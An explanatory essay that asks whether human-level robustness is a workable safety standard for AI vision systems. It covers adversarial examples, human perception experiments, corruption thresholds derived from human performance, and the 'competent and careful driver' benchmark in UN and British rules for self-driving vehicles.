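# Human-level robustness as a safety standard for AI, given that people can be fooled too

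## What robustness is, and what a human benchmark would have to do

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct answers when its input changes, whether the change is accidental, such as rain on a camera lens, or deliberate. Deliberate changes drew wide attention after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely noticeable changes to photographs could make image classifiers give wrong answers. The classifiers were neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following written rules.

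People cope well with changes of that size, so they became the obvious benchmark. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for testing a system against such attacks. One is to measure progress towards human-level abilities, and the paper describes the gap between machines and people on this measure as "astonishingly large". Engineers and regulators often go further and ask that an AI system be at least as hard to fool as a person.

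It is unclear what a requirement of human-level robustness would guarantee, because images can fool people too. Experiments have shifted human judgements with images designed to fool machines. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) did this with images that people saw for less than a tenth of a second. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), larger changes to images moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category.

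Since people can be fooled too, there are three views on what to require of machines. The first is that a machine should withstand whatever people can withstand, and need do no more. The second is that a machine should be harder to fool than a person. The third is that requirements should be based on who might attack the system and what harm would follow, and that human performance is irrelevant.

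### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Write f for a classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image. On the definition that Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, set out, x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x) = y,  f(x + δ) ≠ y,  and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, the classifier is right about the original but wrong about a version with a small change. Researchers call the change, δ, the perturbation, and the largest change the attacker may make, ε, the perturbation budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

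The bars around δ mean the norm of δ, which combines many changes into one number. Take a grey image of three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker adds 4 to every pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(16 + 16 + 16), or about 6.9. A second attacker adds 6 to the first pixel only, so both norms are 6. An L-infinity budget of 5 allows only the first attack, while an L2 budget of 6.5 allows only the second. A robustness score therefore means little without its norm and budget. A common choice for photographs is an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

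Neither norm measures how different two images look. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed small colour photographs by the same L2 amount, once with random noise and once with a pattern computed to keep a particular network's answer correct. He then used a second network as a rough stand-in for a human viewer. It recognised about 49% of the patterned images and only about 15% of the noisy ones.

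A human benchmark also needs a definition of a wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, whether or not the answer differs from human judgement. If it had to differ, nobody could build an adversarial example for a human, since a person can't differ from themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the typical image attack as one where the model errs while "humans still recognize it as part of the original class". That's a fair description of most attacks on machines, but using it to select the test images would guarantee humans a perfect score. Elsayed and colleagues took the correct answer to be the label that people give the clean image, and assumed that a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture is of. People who label the clean image without time pressure therefore set the correct answer, and someone who is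 rushed can still get it wrong.

### How an attack works, and how training resists it

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. The attacker usually starts by running the image through the model and computing the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. They then compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. They change each value by a small step in that direction, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat.

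Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such attacks work because neural networks are nearly linear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 150,000 weights, that increase can be large even when ε is tiny. Random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but it classified none correctly after changes about a sixteenth as large that were computed to fool it.

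An attacker without access to the target's internals can build or borrow another model, attack that one, and try the resulting images on the target. An attack built on one system transfers if it also works on another. Transfer rates vary a great deal. Among the simple digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues compared, images made to defeat one model defeated another between 2% and 87% of the time.

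Transfer matters here because it is almost the only way to compute an attack on a person. As Wichmann and Geirhos point out, human perception provides no gradients, and its responses vary from trial to trial. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends white-box testing on the ground that the strongest attacks measure robustness most accurately. The comparison between people and machines is uneven because only machines face that test. A person's score on transferred images is at best an upper limit on their robustness, since a better-informed attacker might fool them more often.

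The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L for the loss and S for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The inner step looks for the most damaging perturbation in S, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that damage. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack in S can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S, and in practice developers only approximate the inner step.

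Networks have become more robust, but attacks still often fool them. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four of the stronger adversarially trained models for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The models were right on 71–80% of clean images and on 42–62% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

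All of these figures depend on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they want. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness isn't falsifiable. The details of the threat model change what has to be tested. For example, someone disguising malicious software wants it to pass as harmless, but has no interest in making harmless software look malicious. They also don't care how many bytes they change, as long as the program still works. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models.

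### Hard, ambiguous, illusory, adversarial

Arguments about whether people are "vulnerable too" often run together four sorts of image that Wichmann and Geirhos separate.

A hard image is an ordinary, unaltered picture that has a correct answer but on which errors are likely, such as a photo of a distant animal in fog. One popular collection of hard photographs is confusingly named "Natural Adversarial Examples". An ambiguous image supports more than one answer. In the classic drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, neither answer is a mistake. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used duck–rabbit pictures to compare how people and machines resolve them.

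A visual illusion makes observers systematically misjudge something they could check. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at the ends of one line angle outwards and those of the other angle inwards. The lines still look unequal after observers measure them with a ruler and find that they are equal.

To make an adversarial example, Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas, changing no colour value by more than 1% of its range. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, then labelled the photograph a crocodile. Other changes of the same size led it to choose the labels "baseball" and "power drill".

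Adversarial examples are more general than illusions. An illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes, whereas an attacker can alter almost any photograph so that an undefended network gives it almost any label. Wichmann and Geirhos think it exceedingly unlikely that people have a weakness of that kind. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) draws a closer parallel. On one explanation, illusions and adversarial examples both work by presenting a perceptual system with something unlike the natural inputs it handles well. That may be the mechanism, but the generality matters more for a safety standard, because an attacker who can use almost any image is a much bigger problem than one who needs a special drawing.

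### Measuring what people see

People make almost no errors when they have a clear photograph and enough time, which leaves nothing to compare, so experimenters make the task harder, usually by cutting the viewing time. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen, so that everyone looked at the same place. The image then appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each, to interrupt visual processing. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, some images carried the adversarial perturbation turned upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but no longer pushes it towards the wrong answer.

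Psychologists call this a forced choice, because participants must pick an option even if they saw nothing useful. Someone guessing blindly will be right half the time with two options and 6.25% of the time with sixteen, so raw accuracy should be compared with this chance level. On a simple model, a person recognises a share p of the images and guesses at the rest, so with k options their accuracy is p + (1 − p)/k. People managed roughly 75% on unaltered images in that experiment, which with two options corresponds to recognising half of them. With sixteen options, it would mean recognising about 73%. Borji's test design adds a "cannot tell" button so that participants do not have to guess.

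Researchers choose the viewing time as well as the number of options. For *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, 19 people in a darkened room had 2.5 seconds with each picture and earned a bonus for doing well. Reznik and colleagues set no time limit for their 60 online participants. Each arrangement yields a human baseline, the measured human performance to compare a machine with, and there's no reason to expect the baselines to agree.

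### Three tests for a standard

A human benchmark can serve as a safety standard only if people can determine whether a system meets it, some system can meet it, and meeting it reduces the harm the standard exists to prevent. US law already sets similar requirements for vehicle safety standards, each of which must be "practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms".

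"As robust as a person" can refer to different quantities, which makes it hard to measure. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which pairs of robust models disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs, because the researchers chose pictures that provoke disagreement. Still, regulators would need one test for whether a machine keeps its answer when pixels change within a set limit, and another for whether it classifies pictures as people do.

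Elsayed and colleagues observed that if human brains can resist some class of attack, a mechanism for resisting it must exist. If brains fail too, they thought, security research should perhaps turn to systems that stay safe even when some of their parts fail. Human failures would also make human-level robustness easier to reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts networks closer to human level than earlier work had supposed, because people often misread the attacked images too. However, NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, so a developer may have to accept more errors on ordinary inputs to gain resistance to attack.

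How well a robustness standard protects a system depends on what attackers actually do. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, because a system that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Withstanding the small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand others. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else in order to claim unemployment benefits. A limit on changes to pixel values doesn't cover masks. Requiring the system to match a human clerk might have helped, but only as far as clerks can spot masks and deepfakes themselves.

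## The view that machines should tolerate whatever people tolerate

The case for asking machines to match people comes mainly from software engineers who work on self-driving cars. They need written requirements before they can check that a vision system is safe, but vision is hard to specify. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a cyclist, so developers train networks on examples. But people already do this task. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, observe that society takes the perception of a mature, unimpaired adult to be good enough for driving, an assumption also built into driving law. They argue that self-driving cars should have to meet the same standard.

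*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed turning this idea into a test and tried it on an object detection system. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version, in which a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the machine's either. Many earlier robustness tests used changes that people can hardly see, but people can usually still recognise what is in an image altered far more by frost, blur or glare. Measuring where people begin to fail gives engineers a reason to test up to a particular level of frost and no further.

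### Measuring how much an image has changed

The settings of an image-editing program are a poor guide to how much harder an image has become to read. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting applied to a bright photograph can wash the car out. Hu and colleagues therefore built a measure of visual change, Δv, from two existing formulas. The Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio estimates whether a viewer could notice the change at all. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and exceeds 1 when the change improves it. For an original x and an altered version x′:

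Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image,
Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

An image with a VIF of 0.3 thus has a visual change of 0.7. The measure suits noise, blur and changes of colour or brightness, but not geometric changes such as rotation.

To decide which changes to test, the researchers went through a published checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong and kept the 954 that could appear in a single image. They matched these entries to the effects in two software libraries and chose eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values), JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

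### Finding the range that people tolerate

About 2,000 people recruited online took part in the experiment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and participants then chose between "car" and "not car". Each of the eight changes had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers in total.

The researchers sorted the altered images by Δv and, for each kind of change, looked for two points at which people did significantly worse. The first, t_c, is where people's accuracy falls below their accuracy on the originals. The second, t_p, is where their answers match those for the originals less often than they do when the change is very slight. The visual changes below such a point make up the human-tolerated range. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so t_p reflects agreement between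 different people, which is a looser kind of consistency than one person giving the same answer for both versions.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy holds up to (t_c) | Answers hold up to (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour change (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
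| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These limits are high. People could still pick out cars at a glance after blur had removed nearly all of the information that VIF measures. They would probably have tolerated even more with a longer look, so the thresholds are a modest baseline for human ability.

The limits also depend on the pictures. Hu and colleagues recomputed the curves from random subsets of their photographs, got nearly the same results, and concluded that engineers can reuse the thresholds for similar images. But on the tiny, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, both frost thresholds fell to 0.61, so a carmaker with a different camera would need new human data.

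### The two requirements

The first requirement is correctness-preservation. Write m for the system's performance, which for a classifier is its accuracy. Then

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images).

The system must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, provided the alterations stay within the range that people tolerate. Checking this requires correct labels for the test images.

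The second, prediction-preservation, needs no labels. Write s for the share of image pairs on which the system gives the same answer to the original and the altered version. Then

s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε).

Here ε is a very small visual change, not an attacker's budget. The researchers compare against slightly altered images because any system gives the same output for two identical ones, which would set a target of 100% that might be impossible to meet.

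In a small example from the paper, ResNet-50 met the correctness requirement but failed the prediction requirement. It correctly classified one of three original photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness, so its accuracy was 33% both times, which met the correctness requirement. It failed the prediction requirement because it kept its original answer on only five of the six altered images, compared with all three of the least altered ones.

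The example also shows a limit of the method. The human data determine how heavily the test images are distorted, but the pass mark is the machine's own accuracy on clean images. A classifier that is wrong two-thirds of the time can pass, as long as frost or glare makes it no worse. An engineer who wants human-level performance therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy on clean images.

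### Frost, step by step

Suppose an engineer adds artificial frost to a photograph of a car and the result has a VIF of 0.30. Its visual change is 0.70, which is below both frost thresholds (0.84 and 0.91), so both requirements apply. With thicker frost and a VIF of 0.12, the visual change is 0.88, which is above the first threshold but below the second, so only prediction-preservation applies. At a VIF of 0.05, the visual change is 0.95, which is above both thresholds, so the system may fail without breaching either requirement.

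The engineer then generates many frosted images within each range and compares averages. ResNet-50 recognised cars correctly in 99.57% of the originals and 99.07% of the frosted images, half a percentage point short of the first requirement. It also narrowly missed the second, keeping 99.11% of its answers against a target of 99.2%.

To pass officially, a system must meet the target with 95% confidence. If D is the estimated shortfall and σ its standard deviation, the condition is

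D + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the accuracy shortfall was 0.45 percentage points and σ was 0.61, which gives about 1.45, a clear fail. But with σ that large, even a network with no shortfall would fail. To pass, ResNet-50 would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible because it already got 99.5% of the clean ones right. The size of the shortfall is therefore more informative than whether the network passed.

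### What the test of 13 models found

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Several came close to meeting the one for prediction-preservation, and a few had no estimated shortfall for some kinds of change. The researchers take this as a sign that developers could meet the requirements, perhaps by training on images from the whole range of changes that people tolerate.

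They also compared their results with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard sets of images with each kind of corruption applied at five fixed strengths. These strengths don't match the range people tolerate. ImageNet-C covers a narrower range than people can handle for frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, and a wider one for brightness. A system can therefore be marked down for failing on images that people also get wrong, and never be tested on some that people get right.

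A model can score higher on a standard benchmark yet be less reliable across the full range of image corruption that people tolerate. On CIFAR-10-C's frosted images, a specially trained model called RLAT scored 98.8% and an ordinary model scored 97.5%. Across the range of frost that people tolerate, RLAT scored 94.1% and the ordinary model scored 95.7%.

The paper also reports that a model can rank high on accuracy and low on consistency, but this finding is less secure. The main example is a model that came second on accuracy under JPEG compression but last at keeping its answers, and the published figures for JPEG compression can't all be right. They show RLAT losing 4.8 percentage points of accuracy while keeping 97.7% of its answers over the same range of changes. A classifier that loses 4.8 points on a yes-or-no question can have kept at most 95.2% of its answers.

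### A floor where people succeed

The human baseline is a minimum that requires a machine to cope where people cope. Where people fail, the machine is not required to succeed, but it gets no credit for failing either. If thick fog makes people mistake a cyclist for a signpost, a machine that sees the cyclist is better. Salay and Czarnecki say explicitly that they want to preserve human strategies where people decide correctly and do not want to copy human weaknesses.

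Their proposed design borrows a common theory from psychology, that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. An image first passes through an "object normaliser", which removes the effects of lighting, viewpoint and partial obstruction. A neural network then makes a quick guess from how the object looks. If the network's confidence is low and there is time, a slower system reasons about what the object is. For example, flowers tied to a bicycle might confuse the network, but the slower system could identify the flowers and infer that the rider is still a cyclist.

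When a car can't wait for the slow system, the design passes on a short list of possibilities instead of a single guess. Suppose the fast network gives a 55% probability to "cyclist", 40% to "pedestrian" and 5% to "car". Choosing the most likely label would be a mistake if the person is walking beside a bicycle. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the list "cyclist or pedestrian" has a 95% chance of containing the right label, so an action that is safe for both will be safe at least 95% of the time. The car will sometimes be more cautious than necessary, and sometimes no action will be safe for everything on the list.

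Salay and Czarnecki propose this design but do not build it. They would require the normaliser and classifier to work across at least the range that people tolerate, and they cite Hu and colleagues' method as a way to find that range.

### Random changes and worst cases

Critics can object that the test is much weaker than the rule behind it. An attacker's invisible perturbation doesn't affect a person's decision, so under the rule it shouldn't affect the machine's. But the strength of each frost or blur in the test is random, so a system could pass and still be easy to fool on purpose. Hu and colleagues say they target typical conditions and leave specially constructed cases aside.

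One defence of this view is that accidental changes, such as changes in the weather, aren't chosen to cause a crash, so what matters is how often the system fails. A single failure that someone could find by searching may never occur on the road. Outside the human-baseline literature, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly describes training against the worst case as overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) treats this as a separate property from resistance to attack and notes that most research has concentrated on resistance to attack.

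I find this defence convincing for frost, but only if the test reflects how often each condition occurs. The 2022 experiments made every strength of an image change equally likely, although the researchers admit that heavy snow matters less in the tropics. Average frequencies also offer no protection when someone chooses images to cause a failure.

It might be possible to allow large, realistic changes and still search for the worst one, but an ordinary pixel budget is a bad tool for this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each altered some pixel values by as much as 240 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the fruit remained recognisable. A fourth change of the same size turned the picture into something else. A budget that allows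 the first three changes also allows the fourth, so a network that met the requirement would have to keep answering "rose hip" for a picture that no longer showed one.

Their alternative accounts for the direction of a change as well as its size. It uses training images from other classes to estimate which directions would turn the picture into something else, then measures how far a perturbation goes in any of them. A large blur scores low because it doesn't move the picture towards another class. Standard attack programs can search all the low-scoring changes for one that fools the network. The limits come from labelled images rather than experiments with people, but the method shows that a test can allow large changes and still check the worst case.

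Such a search within the range of changes people tolerate would also attack the measure of visual change itself. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all similarity measures based on neural networks are open to attack. VIF is a statistical formula, but a determined search might still find images that score as barely changed even though people can't read them.

### Where people fail

Another objection is that a human floor sets no requirement once people start to fail, which may be when a driver most needs help. In response, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) dropped the cut-off in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* and measured accuracy at every level of visual change from 0 to 1, using 14 kinds of corruption, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants.

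They then drew one accuracy curve for people and one for each model, and used the curves to calculate two scores for each model. For the first, they divided the area between the curves where people were more accurate by the total area under the people's curve, then subtracted the result from 1. This score is 1 when the model is at least as accurate as people at every point. For the second, they divided the area between the curves where the model was more accurate by the total area under the model's curve.

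For example, suppose people get 90% right up to a visual change of 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a model gets 80% and then 60%. The people's total area is 0.80 and the model's is 0.76. People lead by 0.08 over the first stretch and the model leads by 0.04 over the second. The first score is 0.90 and the second about 0.05, so the model is close to human level overall and somewhat better on the most heavily changed images, which a single average would hide.

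No model matched human accuracy across the whole range, and models lagged most on blur. But under Gaussian noise, the best three of the 21 models were more accurate than people once the visual change passed 0.85. A minimum standard that stops near that point would give developers no credit for outperforming people beyond it.

More recent models have gone further. *LAION-C* tested 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, such as covering a picture with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. The best model did far better than the best human participant on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three. These participants had over twelve times as long to look at each picture as those in the study by Shen and colleagues. A human-level standard demands little of machines on tasks where they see better than people.

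Engineers can also set robustness requirements without comparing the system to people. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing everything that can degrade a car's camera, from scratches and dirt to a knock that shifts the lens, and combining the entries into a table of situations. The factors that arise from using the car produce 108 combinations by themselves. A requirement might be that the system locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away in every listed situation, whether or not a person could do so under the same conditions. This approach covers conditions in which people fail, but experts still have to decide what belongs in the table, and the resulting requirement may be one that no system can meet.

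### Errors hidden in an average

A machine can match people's average score and still make mistakes that no person would. Salay and Czarnecki consider this a serious problem for any safety case that compares averages, and they illustrate it mainly with adversarial examples. Two drivers might each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, but few passengers would think them equally safe if one missed only people in dark clothes at night and the other missed someone in plain view at noon.

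They propose grouping test images by how hard people find them and comparing scores within each group. Images that are easy for people should be easy for the machine. They also recommend checking error consistency, which measures how closely the images the machine gets wrong match the ones people get wrong. Unlike grouping by difficulty, this measure conflicts slightly with their wish not to copy human weaknesses, since a machine that made fewer mistakes than people would also share fewer of theirs.

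Better models haven't removed the need for such checks. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu et al., 2025) found that models with higher overall accuracy than people still made consistently different errors. The requirements of 2022 detect only some of these differences. Prediction-preservation can expose a system that changes its answers while its accuracy stays the same, but it is an average, so a few strange failures on easy images would hardly affect it.

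### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) use human judgement mainly to throw out bad tests. Their industrial partner checks photographs of power lines for faults, and wanted to know whether a system developed in South Korea would work in Canadian weather. It used an image generator to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs, which produced 7,623 new images. Some were useless as tests because they showed a white-out in which even an expert couldn't have found a cracked insulator, or had snowflakes in places that made no sense. After the researchers removed disputed cases, only 54% of the remaining images were valid.

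The researchers doubted that one VIF threshold could sort good tests from bad across different sets of images. They trained a classifier on 13 measures of image similarity, including VIF, and had it refer uncertain cases to a person. Even without those referrals, it was on average 4.6% more accurate than the single-threshold method, in a comparison that included the original CIFAR-10 data from Hu and colleagues. To reach 96% accuracy with referrals, people had to label about a fifth of the power-line images and nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images. The method still relies on the range that people tolerate, but finding that range takes more work than applying a single threshold.

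In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI models that answer questions about images. They asked 42 people to read charts damaged by blur, fading, ink stains and other faults at ten levels of severity, and labelled as "easy" the most severe level at which at least 90% of people answered correctly. At that level, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.9%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, fell from 87.8% to 85.5%. Both would fail under the 2022 rule. But up to a tenth of the people also answered incorrectly at that level, so a loss of two or three points doesn't show that the models were more fragile than people.

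*Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning in models that handle both images and text, uses a simpler check. Before testing any model, the researchers inspected images from 34 subject areas at four noise levels, one of which was no noise. They labelled each of the 136 combinations readable if a person could still recover the information needed to answer the question, and excluded the rest from the test. This takes far less effort than an experiment with 2,000 people, but it relies on the inspectors' judgement of what other people could read.

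## The human driver as a legal benchmark

Lawmakers have already written a human benchmark into the rules for self-driving vehicles. They chose a good driver, described as "competent and careful" in UN rules and "careful and competent" in British law. The benchmark covers the whole task of driving, from noticing a hazard to braking for it.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It passed two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for the treaty that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and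 they recognise each other's approvals. The other version is a template that the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national rules.

The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object to No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. Until then it is legally a draft. Treaty records from the United Nations show that No. 157, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, took the same route, with a notice on 22 July 2020 and entry into force on 22 January 2021. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said No. 185 would take effect in "roughly one month", while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the UN working party had told AFP he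 expected January 2027.

The new regulation requires, "as a general concept", a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, according to draft wording quoted by Britain's Department for Transport in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to support the claim that they meet this level with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority then reviews. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

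The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, supported the global template but told the US regulator that the comparison with a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". The template doesn't define the human baseline or explain how a company would show that it had matched it. This is a legal problem in the United States, where vehicle safety standards must be objective.

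The Alliance would prefer objective measures and pass marks for particular driving situations, which it wants the regulator to develop with industry and researchers. It also objected to two absolute rules in the template, that a vehicle must not cause collisions and must obey traffic rules. It proposed instead requiring vehicles to pose no unreasonable risk, which may be no easier to measure. The Department for Transport's summary of responses to a British call for evidence in 2025, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), records that some respondents thought the phrase could be too vague to use.

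### How Britain chose equivalence

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles before publishing their report in January 2022. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

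Average drivers are the easiest benchmark to use, because ordinary crash statistics already describe them. But those statistics include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The fault-free driver is a far stricter standard and, taken literally, allows no crashes that are the vehicle's fault. The competent and careful driver falls between the two, but national crash totals don't show how often such drivers crash.

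Everyone who replied to the Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything else. The Commissions recommended a law requiring ministers to publish a standard. The government of the time then proposed the competent and careful driver as that standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

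The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act left open whether the vehicles should be as safe as those drivers or safer. In the draft principles it published for consultation on 17 June 2026, the government chose equivalence.

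The Department for Transport defended the careful and competent standard by arguing that such a driver is already better than average, so vehicles that match one should reduce harm. It added that UN rules use the same standard, and that extra British requirements would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. It also said that nobody had defined a higher standard. When it asked which behaviours would mark out a better driver, many of the answers repeated those given for a careful and competent one.

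Some respondents in 2025 thought equivalence was too low a standard given what the vehicles can do, and feared that the public would reject vehicles held to it. Others compared self-driving vehicles with trains and aircraft, from which the public expects much more than from human drivers. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above the careful and competent driver could raise public support significantly. One respondent, however, worried that very cautious vehicles would provoke other people to drive aggressively.

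The argument from measurement is the weakest of the government's reasons, because it applies to the chosen standard too. The department admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. If nobody can measure how safe such a driver is, a regulator can't confirm that a vehicle is equally safe, or that it is 20% safer. The argument about delay is stronger, though it only concerns what to require first. The Act allows a higher standard, so a later government could adopt one once enough vehicles are on the road to supply the data.

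The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. Such a target would be hard to verify. If careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles on average, and crashes happen independently, a fleet with the same crash rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without one. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash before its maker could claim with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower. Britain had no large deployments of self-driving vehicles to supply that distance, and collision figures arrive only after a vehicle is on the road. The department added that some police forces' collision records have been unreliable, which makes local comparisons harder.

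### A reference driver made of numbers

Manufacturers still have to turn "competent and careful" into something they can check. A UK proposal (2026) for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is meant to accompany the UN rules, named two approaches. One compares the vehicle with a reference driver, and the other looks for the behaviour of a good driver. Under proposed wording for the document, the human driver is a "technology-neutral comparator", manufacturers may combine approaches, and no approach is considered better than the others.

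*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It forbids these systems to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". As guidance on what is preventable, an annex offers two mathematical models of a reference driver who is competent and careful. If the modelled driver would have avoided the crash, the system should have avoided it too.

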